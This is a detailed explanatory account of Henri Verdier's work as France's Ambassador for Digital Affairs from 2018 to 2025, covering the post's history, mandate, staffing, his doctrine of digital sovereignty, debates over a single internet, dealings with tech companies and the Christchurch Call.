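# Henri Verdier as French Ambassador for Digital Affairs, 2018–2025: the mandate and the practice of digital diplomacy

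## The ambassador's post in 2018 and its place in the Foreign Ministry

Henri Verdier was France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs from 2018 to 2025. He came to the post from business and the technical side of the French state, not from a diplomatic career. He told deputies at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he founded his first internet company in 1995, when France had about 15,000 internet users (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier*, 2020). According to the PublicSpaces conference biography *Henri Verdier*, he later co-founded and ran MFG Labs, a start-up that mined social data, and chaired Cap Digital, a Paris cluster of digital-content firms. In 2013 he took over Etalab, the government's open-data office, and he later headed the interministerial directorate responsible for the state's digital systems. The ambassador's post belongs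 to the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs (the Quai d'Orsay). Its holder represents France abroad on cybersecurity, internet governance, the conduct of large platforms and artificial intelligence.

"Digital diplomacy" can mean diplomats' use of digital tools, especially social media, to reach the public. It can also mean international negotiation over the rules and technical standards for digital technology, and over who sets them. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique, in *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), calls the first *diplomatie numérique* and the second *diplomatie du numérique*. The ministry does not make this distinction and uses *diplomatie numérique* for the negotiations, which were Verdier's job.

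Companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in those negotiations alongside governments, including at ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. This is called multistakeholder governance, whereas in multilateral governance only states negotiate. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères had already asked in its 2017 strategy for a diplomacy able to bring public authorities, companies, researchers and civil society into dialogue. The ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2020*, the ambassador's activity report for that year, states the aim of shared governance among the same four groups.

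### From adviser to ambassador

An ordinary ambassador represents France to a particular country or international organisation, with powers set by a 1979 decree. A thematic ambassador covers a subject instead and works from Paris. In *Rapport d'information sur les ambassadeurs thématiques*, the senators Delahaye and Féraud (2020) trace the practice to August 1998, when President Jacques Chirac asked for ambassadors for matters such as the environment, human rights and organised crime. The ministry named the first three in 2000 and had 27 by 2011. By January 2020 the number had fallen to 20. Ten of them belonged to the ministry's own corps, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, so outsiders were common in these posts.

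The title of ambassador gives its holder access. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, told the Senate in 2019 that without it the ambassador for migration could not meet some of the people he had to deal with, including heads of state. The ministry also told the senators that the rank lends authority in work with other ministries. Delahaye and Féraud read the constitution as requiring appointment by decree in the Council of Ministers, but this had been the general rule only since 2016. They found no text that sets out what a thematic ambassador may do, so the content of each post depends on the mission letter (*lettre de mission*), in which the minister sets the ambassador's tasks. According to the senators' table, five of the twenty thematic ambassadors in office on 1 January 2020 had no mission letter.

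The digital post reached its present form through several changes of title, which Renaissance Numérique reconstructs as follows.

| Year | Holder | Title | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bertrand de La Chapelle | Adviser for international negotiations on the internet | France had a named negotiator |
| 2006 | Bertrand de La Chapelle | Thematic ambassador and special envoy for the information society | The negotiator gained an ambassador's rank |
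| 2011 | Richard Boidin | Special representative for international negotiations on digital matters | The title covered digital matters generally, without the rank |
| 2013 | David Martinon | Special representative for negotiations on the information society and digital development | The work centred on internet governance |
| 2015 | David Martinon | Ambassador for cyber-diplomacy and the digital economy | Cybersecurity joined the portfolio |
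| 2017 | David Martinon | Ambassador for Digital Affairs (*ambassadeur pour le numérique*) | Terrorist content and information manipulation joined it |
| 2018 | Henri Verdier | Ambassador for Digital Affairs | The title stayed; economic diplomacy gradually gained weight |

The post first covered the governance of the internet as a network. La Chapelle was first appointed in the year of the Tunis session of the World Summit on the Information Society, the United Nations conference at which states argued over how the internet should be run. The post took on security a decade later and the policing of online content last. Another part of the French state also handled each new subject, which helps to explain why coordination takes up so much of the job description.

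Sources do not fully agree on the titles in the table. An annex to the same Renaissance Numérique note lists Martinon as special representative until 2017, which leaves his rank between 2015 and 2017 in some doubt. In the short history he gave the Assemblée nationale, Verdier said the post became a thematic ambassadorship only under Martinon, and he did not mention La Chapelle's 2006 title. The post already had an economic side before 2018. *Ambassadeur pour le Numérique* (refreketu, 2017), a user's post on a free-software site, relayed the announcement of Martinon's new title in November 2017 and listed export support for digital companies among his tasks, alongside cybersecurity, internet governance and free expression online. The source is weak, but it is consistent with the words "digital economy" in the 2015 title. Verdier probably inherited the economic task and expanded it.

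Verdier had built internet companies and run public data systems, whereas his predecessor, Martinon, was a senior civil servant who had been spokesman for President Nicolas Sarkozy and consul general in Los Angeles. After the digital post, Martinon became ambassador to Afghanistan.

### The decree, the first day and the mission letter

The decree appointing Verdier is dated 24 October 2018, but sources differ on when he started. Renaissance Numérique has him in the post from November. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *Rapport d'activité 2019* says he took up his duties on 15 December 2018, and the ministry is the better authority because it employed him. France launched the Paris Call, a voluntary text on security in cyberspace, on 12 November 2018, before he took up his duties, so the launch cannot be credited to his work as ambassador.

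The mission letter came later still. Renaissance Numérique, citing the ministry's activity report for 2020, dates its approval to 3 June 2019, five and a half months after Verdier began. Delahaye and Féraud confirm that he had a letter by 1 January 2020 but give no date for it. If the June date is right, the minister's letter would have confirmed work Verdier was already doing. By then he had attended talks in London in January, visited the large platforms in San Francisco in April, and negotiated the Christchurch Call on terrorist content, which France and New Zealand launched on 15 May.

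It may also have required him to account for his work, but the senators' report contains two versions of the same table, one with "yes" against his name in the column for a required activity report and the other with "no". He did produce a report, which fewer than half of his fellow thematic ambassadors had done. In July 2020 the ministry's secretary-general limited thematic posts to three years with a possible extension, but Verdier stayed for more than six years.

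In every official account, the ambassador's core task is to coordinate the drafting of France's positions on international questions that involve digital change, and then to promote those positions to other states and to public and private bodies. He had to obtain a common French line before he could defend it abroad. Verdier told deputies that his first duty was to give coherence to a digital diplomacy that the ministry had built up piece by piece, as problems arose.

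The official accounts differ on how to divide the subject matter. In the 2019 report the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères lists five fields and attributes them to the mission letter:

1. innovation and breakthrough technologies, AI in particular;
2. the security and stability of the digital space;
3. human rights, democratic values and the French language online;
4. the influence and attractiveness of French digital companies and organisations;
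5. internet governance.

A year later, the 2020 report of the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères lists four fields. It no longer lists innovation and AI as a separate field, but notes that constant innovation, including in AI, keeps reshaping the other four. AI still appears later in the report, under "cross-cutting actions", with almost the same heading and the added aim of an international governance framework. The ministry gives no reason for the move. It was most likely a regrouping, since AI raises questions of security, trade, rights and technical standards at once and so fits poorly as a separate field beside them. Renaissance Numérique attributes the four-field version to the letter of June 2019. The ministry attributes five fields to the letter in a report that reproduces it in the opening pages, which is stronger evidence of what the letter contained.

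### The compass

Soon after he arrived, Verdier drew a diagram of digital diplomacy, which he called the compass (*la boussole*). It has four fields around a centre, and he explained it to deputies at the Assemblée nationale hearing in October 2020.

Security covers protecting infrastructure against attack and dealing with hostile foreign content, terrorist material and images of child abuse, whose removal requires international decisions. Verdier stressed that France wants to keep the protection of networks separate from the regulation of what people publish on them, whereas some states treat both as part of a single doctrine of information warfare. A government that holds that doctrine can present control of speech as cyber-defence.

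Much of the work on security took place at the United Nations, where Verdier led the French delegations to two parallel groups on the behaviour of states in cyberspace. The United States had initiated one, a limited group of government experts, and Russia the other, which was open to all member states. According to Verdier, both had ended up paralysed, and France proposed replacing them with a single Programme of Action once their work was over. The ministry describes this as a permanent body that would help states carry out norms they had already agreed, so that they would not have to renegotiate them. Verdier also held regular cyber dialogues with individual governments, which in 2019 were those of the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Japan and Russia.

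By Verdier's count, internet governance involves at least seventeen bodies that set standards. The ambassador held the French seat at ICANN and attended the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on the subject. He also represented France at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, when the finance ministry did not. France's position on who should decide in these bodies is ambiguous. In its 2019 report, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères says that the participation of many kinds of actor is inherent in the internet's structure, and in the next sentence commits France to a "multilateral" approach, a term for dealings between states. Verdier's remarks to deputies suggest that the ambiguity was more than loose drafting. He wanted a stronger Forum, open to all parties and able to settle its own debates, but he also wanted it to recognise a place for states.

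The ambassador shared economic diplomacy with others more than any other part of his work. French embassies keep in touch with French Tech, the network of French start-ups, and he met companies on his travels and promoted their products. But the economy ministry represented France in the OECD negotiations on taxing digital business, the largest economic issue in this area during the period. The ministry conceded in its 2019 report that making French firms more attractive would take further effort in 2020.

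Verdier called the remaining field a "diplomacy of values" rather than using the usual term, influence. It covered access to culture and education, freedom of expression and of the press, the French language, development aid and net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Some of this was older French policy applied in a new setting, with the French Development Agency and the Institut français as partners. Other work was new, such as his office's 2019 offer to help countries that wanted to write their own data-protection laws.

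The compass has a "centre of expertise" at its centre. Verdier told deputies that his team was often the first with the technical ability to analyse a new subject, such as Libra (the digital currency that Facebook was planning), blockchain or AI. As in the 2020 report, AI appears here as a subject to be understood on behalf of all four fields. The team also wrote software. In March 2019 Verdier set up a group to build open-source tools against information manipulation, including one to detect Twitter accounts that might be automated. By 2020 the team was developing another program to track changes in technology companies' terms of use.

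Few countries had put all this under one person. Verdier said that comparable developed states had the same functions but, except for Germany and Sweden, split them among ministries. A cyber negotiator might work in the foreign ministry while the economy ministry handled internet governance and the interior ministry dealt with terrorist content.

### Foreign policy and the rest of the state

The mandate covers France's external policy, while other parts of government handle domestic digital policy. The deputies who questioned Verdier in 2020 were preparing a report on national and European digital sovereignty, so they asked him about industry, competition and data law. He gave his views on all of these, but several times he referred them to the department in charge. When a deputy asked how French companies could secure their data transfers to the United States, he said he could not say and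 directed her to the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. He also said that the economy ministry was leading the thinking on dominant platforms. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères separates digital diplomacy from the plan to modernise its own computer systems, although the same report lists support for the ministry's digital build-up among the ambassador's activities.

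Verdier's work abroad depended on constant coordination within the French government. He took part in the interministerial body that analyses cyberattacks and prepares the state's response, and he dealt daily with the ministries of the economy, the interior, justice, the armed forces and culture, depending on the issue. He also worked with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, and with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Verdier, who had previously run a civilian digital directorate, told deputies he was surprised to find that cooperation with the ministries for security and justice was sometimes smoother than his old directorate's meetings on civilian matters.

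Within the Quai d'Orsay, the ambassador comes under the secretariat-general, the top of the ministry's administration, rather than a policy directorate. According to Renaissance Numérique, Verdier had no central department for digital diplomacy behind him like the bureau the United States created in its State Department. He worked through what he called a matrix, in which a director responsible for a region and another responsible for a theme may both have a say on a digital question. He worked with the directorate for strategic affairs and disarmament on cybersecurity at the UN, with the directorate-general for globalisation on the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had initiated, and with the directorate for economic diplomacy on company promotion. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale that the task was to "secrete" a collective intelligence. The post carries a duty to coordinate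 the directorates but no formal power to command them, and outside observers have since disputed how this arrangement affected his influence.

### The people behind the post

Verdier started with a team of three. The English summary of the first activity report, the Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs' *2019 Annual Report*, describes them as technical advisers, one each from the Foreign Ministry, ANSSI and the economy ministry, so the team was interministerial from the start. Senators Delahaye and Féraud also count three support staff for 2019, but they list a junior-grade official, a person on a fixed-term contract and a person on an occasional contract. The two lists probably overlap only in part, since the senators were counting staff the Foreign Ministry reported as support for its ambassadors. By October 2020 Verdier had a team of five.

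Sources differ on how many officials across the ministry handled digital files. The English summary for 2019 gives about thirty for this "digital team". The full French report for the same year gives nearly fifty in the central administration, and Verdier cited fifty in 2020. The French total includes information-systems specialists and contract staff as well as diplomats, which may explain the difference. These officials did not report to Verdier. He told deputies that four of them negotiated on international law in cyberspace and two worked on the removal of terrorist content, while others dealt with development aid or cultural policy.

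In 2019, the ministry named 108 "digital correspondents" in its embassies and missions. They followed digital questions on top of their existing jobs, such as deputy head of mission or economic attaché. A few posts, including Pretoria, Athens and the mission to the United Nations, set up small working groups across their services.

Renaissance Numérique reports seven full-time equivalents for June 2025, near the end of Verdier's term, but this figure includes the ambassador, an apprentice and an intern. Without them, the team consisted of a deputy, three policy officers and an assistant, the same total of five as in 2020.

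## Verdier's case for digital diplomacy and the French strategy

Verdier defended a doctrine that predated his appointment. Jean-Yves Le Drian presented France's international digital strategy on 15 December 2017 at thecamp, a technology campus in Aix-en-Provence, exactly a year before Verdier took up the post. Le Drian thanked Verdier's predecessor, David Martinon, among others, for working on it. Verdier added a sharper argument and some vocabulary of his own, which he set out most fully at the Assemblée nationale hearing of 15 October 2020.

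### The strategy of December 2017

The Ministère de l’Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *Stratégie internationale de la France pour le numérique* has three pillars:

1. An open, diverse and trusted digital world. This covers internet governance, affordable access, the variety of languages online, disinformation and international law in cyberspace.
2. A European internet that balances civil liberties, growth and security. Here the ministry places data protection, the transparency of platforms, competition, tax and the control of essential infrastructure.
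3. The influence, attractiveness and security of France and its digital companies, from export support to cyber-defence.

The first and last pillars are connected. Multistakeholder governance gives companies a large role, so the ministry reasons that a state's influence over the internet depends on the weight of its digital economy, and that French influence therefore depends largely on promoting French companies beyond France and Europe. This helps to explain why one ambassador dealt with both start-ups and domain names. It also invites suspicion, because when France asks for more diversity in the bodies that run the internet, it is partly asking for more room for its own firms.

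According to the ministry, the United States plays a dominant role in those bodies, and some states use this to justify building closed national networks. The ministry considers such fragmentation as undesirable as the hegemony of a single actor. In the preface, Le Drian and Mounir Mahjoubi, then secretary of state for digital affairs, reject both closure and laissez-faire and propose "another way".

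Le Drian (2017), in *Présentation de la stratégie internationale de la France pour le numérique*, was blunter about the companies, comparing those that control digital flows to the empires that once controlled land and sea routes. He also warned that firms holding enormous quantities of information become single points of failure in a network whose strength is that it survives the loss of any part.

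Le Drian believed that existing international law, including the UN Charter, already applies to states in cyberspace, so a major cyberattack could in some circumstances justify self-defence. He did not want a new body of law for states, but diplomats had to work out how to apply the existing law. He did want new rules for private companies, including a ban on "hackback", in which a company that is attacked strikes back on its own authority. He called for a corps of digital diplomats to work on these questions, and recalled that France had trained diplomats in nuclear questions after the Second World War.

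### Why states should negotiate

In its activity report for 2019, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères names three developments that made digital diplomacy necessary. Set out as an argument, they run as follows:

1. Digital technology increasingly determines the security, sovereignty and prosperity of nations.
2. Cross-border companies and open technologies play a growing part in this.
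3. States react by exploiting these changes or by regulating them, and their reactions can damage the benefits of the digital revolution, international law, human rights and relations between states.
4. States therefore need a diplomacy for digital technology.

Verdier's case for negotiation depends mainly on his claim about how states react to digital technology. States need to negotiate because their rules conflict and because some governments use the technology against each other or against their own citizens. Without these problems, a government could write its own rules and enforce them on any company that wanted its customers, even though the technology is important and crosses borders. The argument does not show that negotiation will succeed, and Verdier himself said that the UN talks on cyberspace had stalled.

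Verdier also drew on history, telling deputies that the countries that led the industrial revolution dominated the world for a long time afterwards, and that some governments now believe mastery of digital technology will decide their fate for the next three centuries. He called the result a race for hegemony.

By 2020, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères had become more specific. Its report that year, written during the pandemic, attributes rising tension in the digital world to four trends. First, the rivalry between the United States and China could organise digital technology around two hostile models and eventually break up the internet itself. Second, a handful of companies set standards in practice, without credible competitors or democratic safeguards. Third, the platforms' business models have harmful side effects, such as the "filter bubbles" created by targeting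 algorithms, which may contribute to radicalisation. Fourth, some states, faced with problems they cannot master, censor the internet or use it for authoritarian ends. The third trend is the least well supported, because the ministry cites no research on filter bubbles and researchers disagree about how common they are.

Verdier made the case to deputies mostly through examples. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to Verdier, the company spent hours debating the definition of terrorism. The United States did not yet treat violent far-right extremism as terrorism, he said, and states had never agreed on a definition. Facebook therefore had to settle in an emergency a question that governments had left open. This is a good argument for diplomacy, because a stricter national law would not have given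 Facebook a definition that held across borders. But Verdier gave no source for the hours of debate, and a video of a massacre presumably broke the platform's rules on violence whatever the killer's motive, so the lack of an agreed definition may explain less of the delay than he implied.

His other example came from his time at the state's digital directorate. In 2018 Google changed what it charged for displaying Google Maps on other websites, and some users had to pay a hundred times more. Verdier saw sub-prefectures, the local offices of the state, close websites because they could not afford the fee of about €3,000 a year. They had built a public service on terms that a supplier could change suddenly. He said most French start-ups were in the same position, because their smartphone apps depend on half a dozen companies that know more about the market than the start-ups do.

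Central purchasing, competition law or a free map might have kept those websites open, but a treaty would not have. The Google Maps case is about dependence, which Verdier discussed as a matter of sovereignty.

### Sovereignty as strategic autonomy

The French phrase *souveraineté numérique* predates the strategy by about a decade. At another Assemblée nationale hearing in 2026, a witness who had assisted the French ambassador in an earlier negotiation traced the phrase's first known use to a text they had helped write about twenty years earlier. The text already linked technological power to a "democratic project".

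Verdier made the same connection in an interview with Alina Polyakova, president of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The undated interview most likely took place in early 2022, because the EU's two main platform laws were still proposals and Verdier said his book on the "business of hate" would appear in two weeks. Polyakova pointed out that autocratic governments also speak of digital sovereignty. Verdier replied that they mean the state's right to do as it likes, whereas France starts from the people. If voters make a decision about privacy, for example, it counts for little unless the state is strong and autonomous enough to carry it out. A company that refuses to apply a law it dislikes is therefore a problem for democracy as well as for the government.

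Verdier usually illustrated his argument with political advertising. He told deputies that American campaigns use databases holding 50 pieces of information on each of 200 million people and send out thousands of different messages. (He told Polyakova the figure was 200 pieces per voter.) European countries restrict such advertising, limit campaign spending and protect privacy, and Verdier argued that companies should not be able to undo that choice by declaring it out of date.

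Verdier told deputies that a country can seek sovereignty through protectionism, behind a firewall, or through hegemony. France proposed a "third way", strategic autonomy, which he described as the ability to make its own decisions on privacy regulation, industrial policy, cybersecurity doctrine and which suppliers to ban. Renaissance Numérique (2022) quotes him drawing the same contrast between autonomy and hegemony. The alternatives were slightly different in 2017, when Le Drian and Mahjoubi contrasted closure with laissez-faire. Verdier replaced laissez-faire with dominance over others, which allowed him to offer the French model to countries that feared both Washington and Beijing.

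Autonomy in this sense does not require French ownership. Verdier said that even a French supplier can leave its customer without room for manoeuvre because of the law or the technology, and that the freedom to change suppliers can itself be part of a sovereignty strategy. Several countries can also be autonomous together. On cybersecurity, he wanted strong national agencies that share information and common criteria, such as a single scale for the severity of attacks. He called this "interoperable sovereignty" and thought it could build European power without transferring authority to Brussels.

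### The four parts of sovereignty

Le Drian had divided European strategic autonomy into technology, regulation and cyber-defence capabilities. Verdier gave deputies a broader list of four parts, which he also credited to the minister.

Verdier put security first because debates on sovereignty, which usually grow out of trade or industrial policy, tend to neglect it. In his view, a country is not sovereign if a foreign power can "unplug" it at will or if it hands over the source code of its electrical installations.

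Verdier argued that the power to create matters more in digital technology than elsewhere, because inventors create the fields that governments later regulate. Nobody thought of regulating search engines or social networks before they existed. He included culture and research in this creative power, as well as companies, and noted that San Francisco's digital firms had profited from Los Angeles's film and content industry.

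Verdier's model for the power to set norms was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He cited similar laws in California and Mexico, a bill in India and an agreement with Japan. Mexico is a weak example, since its law on data held by companies dates from 2010, before the GDPR. Verdier did not believe that Europe could specialise in rules and leave the companies to America. He said that the GDPR grew out of forty years of French work on data protection, and that a country without its own researchers and inventors would not know what to regulate.

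The last part is control of the resources on which others build, as in the Google Maps case. Europe needed an industrial policy for this, but Verdier admitted that each European answer tends to turn into fifteen national ones. He added that in a winner-take-all market, copying the leader means starting out beaten. He had more hope for Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project meant to make different providers' services work together rather than to choose a champion.

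He also proposed digital commons, resources that a community maintains and anyone may use, such as Wikipedia or the map OpenStreetMap. Nobody can close them or raise the price of the data. A sub-prefecture that used OpenStreetMap might still have to pay someone to host its maps, but it could change hosts. Verdier also saw a use for commons in development policy. Some countries hesitated between Chinese infrastructure and an offer from Facebook, and France could help them build on open-source software instead. The French Development Agency was beginning to finance such projects.

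In 2017, the ministry had supported free software and open content in a passage on cultural and linguistic diversity. Verdier made them part of the argument about power. The official texts only partly reflected this change. The fourth sovereignty project in the 2020 report is access to "essential digital infrastructure" and its protection, with no mention of commons.

Practice lagged further behind. Masutti (2024), in *Communs numériques et souveraineté*, argues that multinationals have pushed community alternatives to the margins and even drained their resources, and that the state has indulged these companies. In 2026 the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Souveraineté numérique* still described free software as attracting little investment despite its capacity to reduce dependence, and proposed a dedicated body, a *Fabrique des Communs Numériques*. Public money has begun to follow. The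 *EuroCommons* programme, run by the Caisse des Dépôts, the French state's investment institution, brings large organisations together to plan and finance their move away from proprietary software. It puts European organisations' spending on non-European digital technology at €264 billion a year, and the commons Verdier advocated remain a small remedy for dependence on that scale.

### One internet or several

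Verdier told deputies that France defended a free, open, safe and unified internet, and that splitting it into regional networks would harm the economy and even world peace. Laure de La Raudière, a deputy who said she was being deliberately provocative, asked whether the French position was realistic and what its advantages and drawbacks were. She said that China already had its own internet, the United States was moving to ban the Chinese app TikTok, and American firms dominated everywhere outside China. She suggested that with regional internets, Europe could apply its own laws clearly at home and sign cooperation agreements with the rest of the world.

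Verdier replied by discussing each layer of the internet in turn. The TCP/IP protocols, the common rules by which machines exchange data, form the base. The Chinese company Huawei had proposed a replacement at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but some countries would never accept it, and he thought the common base could survive. In the layer above, some governments require operators to use a national domain-name system, which they filter to remove sites they dislike. A resourceful user can still get round the filter with a virtual private network. Applications form the top layer, and states can and do ban them. India had removed TikTok from the app store, and Verdier accepted that such a ban might be a negotiating tactic. He said the internet would not be the same everywhere or come under the same laws, but its core was worth preserving and this was still possible.

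This concedes a lot, because for most people the internet consists of the applications and sites they can reach, and Verdier expected more conflict and protectionism there. His point about private networks is also weak. He admitted that such censorship works on most users, and a filter that stops nearly everyone achieves most of what a censor wants.

Verdier had a better answer to La Raudière's claim that regional networks would let Europe enforce its laws. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, he told her, "are not the internet". They are private spaces with their own terms of use, and their owners design them to hold attention and sell advertising. Europe can therefore regulate them without changing the internet's protocols, and gain much of what she wanted without splitting the network. He did not give the cost-benefit account she had asked for, saying only that fragmentation would harm growth,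 free expression and understanding between peoples.

Polyakova pressed him on the same point, asking whether digital sovereignty was compatible with free flows of data within Europe and across the Atlantic. Verdier again distinguished the internet, which he wanted to keep single and open, from the web and the social networks that came later. But he said there was "no need for a single global data market" and that such a market was not a fundamental right. When she observed that Chinese citizens see a very different internet, he called this sad but said the technical infrastructure was the same.

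The two exchanges show that the French commitment to a single internet covered only shared protocols and addresses, and left each democracy free to set rules for data and platforms. That position is coherent, but Verdier did not tell Polyakova which transatlantic data flows could continue under it.

### Shielded companies and laws that cross borders

Verdier acknowledged to deputies that French talk of sovereignty had a credibility problem. France, he said, had perhaps too often invoked sovereignty to defend struggling companies close to those in power, or out of a protectionist impulse. "We are suffering for it today," he added.

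*Digital Sovereignty*, from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), reports that American policymakers often saw European measures as protectionist and unfair to US companies, although their view had evolved. Portuese (2022), in *Digital France*, treats digital sovereignty as a Gaullist quest for grandeur and notes that its exact meaning is still disputed. Verdier's definition answers the charge of protectionism in principle. But the ministry's strategy makes promoting French firms a condition of French influence, so foreign negotiators still had reason to ask whose interests a proposal served.

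Verdier also admitted that there were problems with laws that a state applies beyond its borders. Europe applies the GDPR this way, to protect people in the EU against foreign companies too. Verdier defended this, but said that governments were now using extraterritorial laws as instruments of power and that the growing number of them created legal uncertainty. He said that declaring a text extraterritorial did not solve everything, and that Europe could not excuse itself by saying that others had started it.

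When the chairman, Jean-Luc Warsmann, asked him to go further, Verdier said that a foreign authority seeking data held in Europe must go through the state concerned, whatever its reasons, because judicial cooperation exists for that purpose. On other uses of extraterritorial law, he said only that they should be a last resort, and he promised a written contribution prepared with the ministry's lawyers. The issue is difficult because the power to set norms, one of his four parts of sovereignty, owes much of its force to the GDPR's reach beyond Europe.

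### From 2021 to 2026

In 2022 Verdier was optimistic about the United States. He told Polyakova that the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 had convinced Americans that some regulation was needed, and that the Biden administration was returning to multilateral work. Four years later, testifying under oath to an Assemblée nationale inquiry into digital dependence, he described American power as the main danger.

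Verdier now cited the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom President Trump had sanctioned for his work there. Verdier said Guillou lost access overnight to Amazon, Uber and even some French services, because somewhere in the chain a company such as PayPal was subject to US law. Unlike the Google Maps case, in which a company had raised a price, this one involved a government using companies to punish an individual. Verdier complained that the EU had never activated the "blocking" regulation that might have countered the sanctions.

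Verdier's doctrine changed less than the threat it addressed. He still ruled out complete independence, and said that even the United States had backed down in a trade dispute when China threatened to raise the price of rare earths. He wanted a balance of power in which others could not ignore Europe, and listed four levers: support for start-ups, national integration of an industry, regulation and open standards. In 2020 he had warned deputies against confusing national integration with sovereignty, but he now accepted it for sectors such as defence. He cautioned, however, that "it is not enough to change the tyrant's nationality", and that replacing an American monopoly with a French one would help neither democracy nor the market.

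India had given Verdier a working model, in which the state requires banks to implement free, standard payment interfaces and more than 600 private services use them to compete. Google is a major player but owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot shut anyone else out. This comes closer to solving the Google Maps problem than anything he had offered in 2020, and it relies more on public technical design than on diplomacy.

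Verdier remained convinced that regulation belongs at European level, and gave Google's dealings with newspapers as an example. When Spain tried to make Google pay newspapers for their content, Google closed its news service there and hinted that it would do the same in Germany. It began to pay after the EU adopted its copyright directive. Verdier said the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets could have worked, and that the companies had been calmly preparing to comply. But the American government had since shown itself ready to retaliate in any field, even defence, and he did not know whether the EU's size would be enough for its rules to hold.

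Verdier also said that France had won much of the argument over digital sovereignty among its neighbours. In his first years as ambassador, he recalled, European colleagues met the idea with sceptical smiles and thought the French arrogant. At his last meeting with them, one joked that Trump had turned the British into Europeans and the Europeans into Gaullists. This is Verdier's own account, and he had an interest in telling it. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Digital Sovereignty*, however, describes a widening difference over what sovereignty means between France and Germany, one of the countries with which Verdier had said France could be sovereign.

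Verdier revised his position most sharply in 2026, after leaving the post, in the Open Government Partnership essay *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*. He wrote that governments had agreed on broad principles for AI but had done "almost nothing to alter Silicon Valley's trajectory". He thought even the European laws he had once presented as a source of power, including the GDPR, missed the essential point, that citizens should decide the technology's direction after an informed debate. He still defended the French initiatives of his years as ambassador and their multistakeholder method, but he now wrote that principles were not enough without infrastructure, institutions and practical cooperation.

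## Work with companies and civil society

Verdier told the Assemblée nationale in October 2020 that the big technology companies had to be part of the solution, but that France saw them as economic forces and not as sovereign states. "We have no embassy to the GAFA," he said, using the French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He still met the companies often. In San Francisco in April 2019, he and his British, German and European Commission counterparts met Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, as well as smaller services such as Dropbox and the Internet Archive. In 2020 he held talks with Amazon Web Services and TikTok, among others.

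The activity reports for 2019 and 2020, written by the ambassador's own office, are the fullest record of this work. For 2019, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères counts 35 missions abroad, 36 conferences and more than 20 countries. These figures are good evidence of where Verdier went and whom he met, but weak evidence that anything changed as a result.

### The Danish alternative

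In January 2017 Denmark's foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced an ambassador to the technology industry because the companies "have become a type of new nations". Marzouki and Calderaro (2022), in *Global Internet Governance*, take the remark as a sign of how central diplomacy had become to digital disputes. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, worked from Silicon Valley and called his job "techplomacy". Verdier told deputies that the Danish post had roughly the same scope as his own, except that Denmark envisaged negotiating with the technology giants.

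The contrast was less sharp than he made it sound. *Techplomacy*, an academic paper comparing the two countries, quotes the French ministry's November 2017 announcement that the ambassador was "to conduct direct dialogue with the big US digital platforms". The paper asks whether such posts are new or just another form of economic, scientific or public diplomacy, and whether they contribute to a world politics that private companies increasingly organize. Marzouki (2021) puts the worry more strongly in a later paper with the same main title, asking whether this diplomacy is the latest form of neoliberalism, in which governments recognize platforms as states in their own right, and what that would do to democratic values.

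Verdier answered the question of recognition by refusing to give the companies the rank of states, but this did not settle who makes the rules. A government can deny a company an embassy and still end up advising a body that companies run, as France did in its work on terrorist content.

Denmark has since moved some way towards the French position. On 1 August 2023 it moved its ambassador to Copenhagen, leaving a team in California to deal with the companies day to day. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* explained that technology questions now reached far beyond the American West Coast, and that the ambassador needed to work more closely with other EU members, Asia, Africa and multilateral bodies. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) argued in a policy brief that Denmark had to do more than try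 to change behaviour by talking to Silicon Valley's leaders. The ministry's 2024 *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* takes a position close to Verdier's, stating that setting rules for technology "remains a political responsibility".

Denmark, however, kept the original idea. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still describes direct dialogue with companies as something the office does "like any embassy". The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, which gave France, as a member state, a permanent presence near the companies. *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) counts more than two dozen countries that have taken up tech diplomacy in some form. But Marzouki and Calderaro found that almost none of the ambassadors other countries had named since 2017 followed the Danish model.

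### The Christchurch Call

The Christchurch Call is the best test of the French method, because it had a specific problem to solve. After the attack of 15 March 2019, Facebook could take down the killer's live video, but users kept uploading copies. Verdier told deputies that in the following week users tried to repost it a million times on Facebook and 400,000 times on YouTube. No company could deal with this alone, since a video that one platform blocks can reappear on another.

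France and New Zealand negotiated a text in two months. The April visit to San Francisco came midway through the negotiations, and Verdier also met Californian civil society groups there. The two governments launched the Call on 15 May. It commits governments and companies to work together to remove terrorist and violent extremist content online. By 31 July 2020, according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, it had the support of 48 states, the European Commission, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and eight internet companies.

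Verdier described a division of roles. States detect and report terrorist content, and do not use the system to remove material they merely dislike. Companies take the content down within an hour and are open about what they do. Civil society checks that states legislate properly and respect the rights of the defence, and can also help find terrorist content. He was proud of having worked with New Zealand to build rules fit for states under the rule of law.

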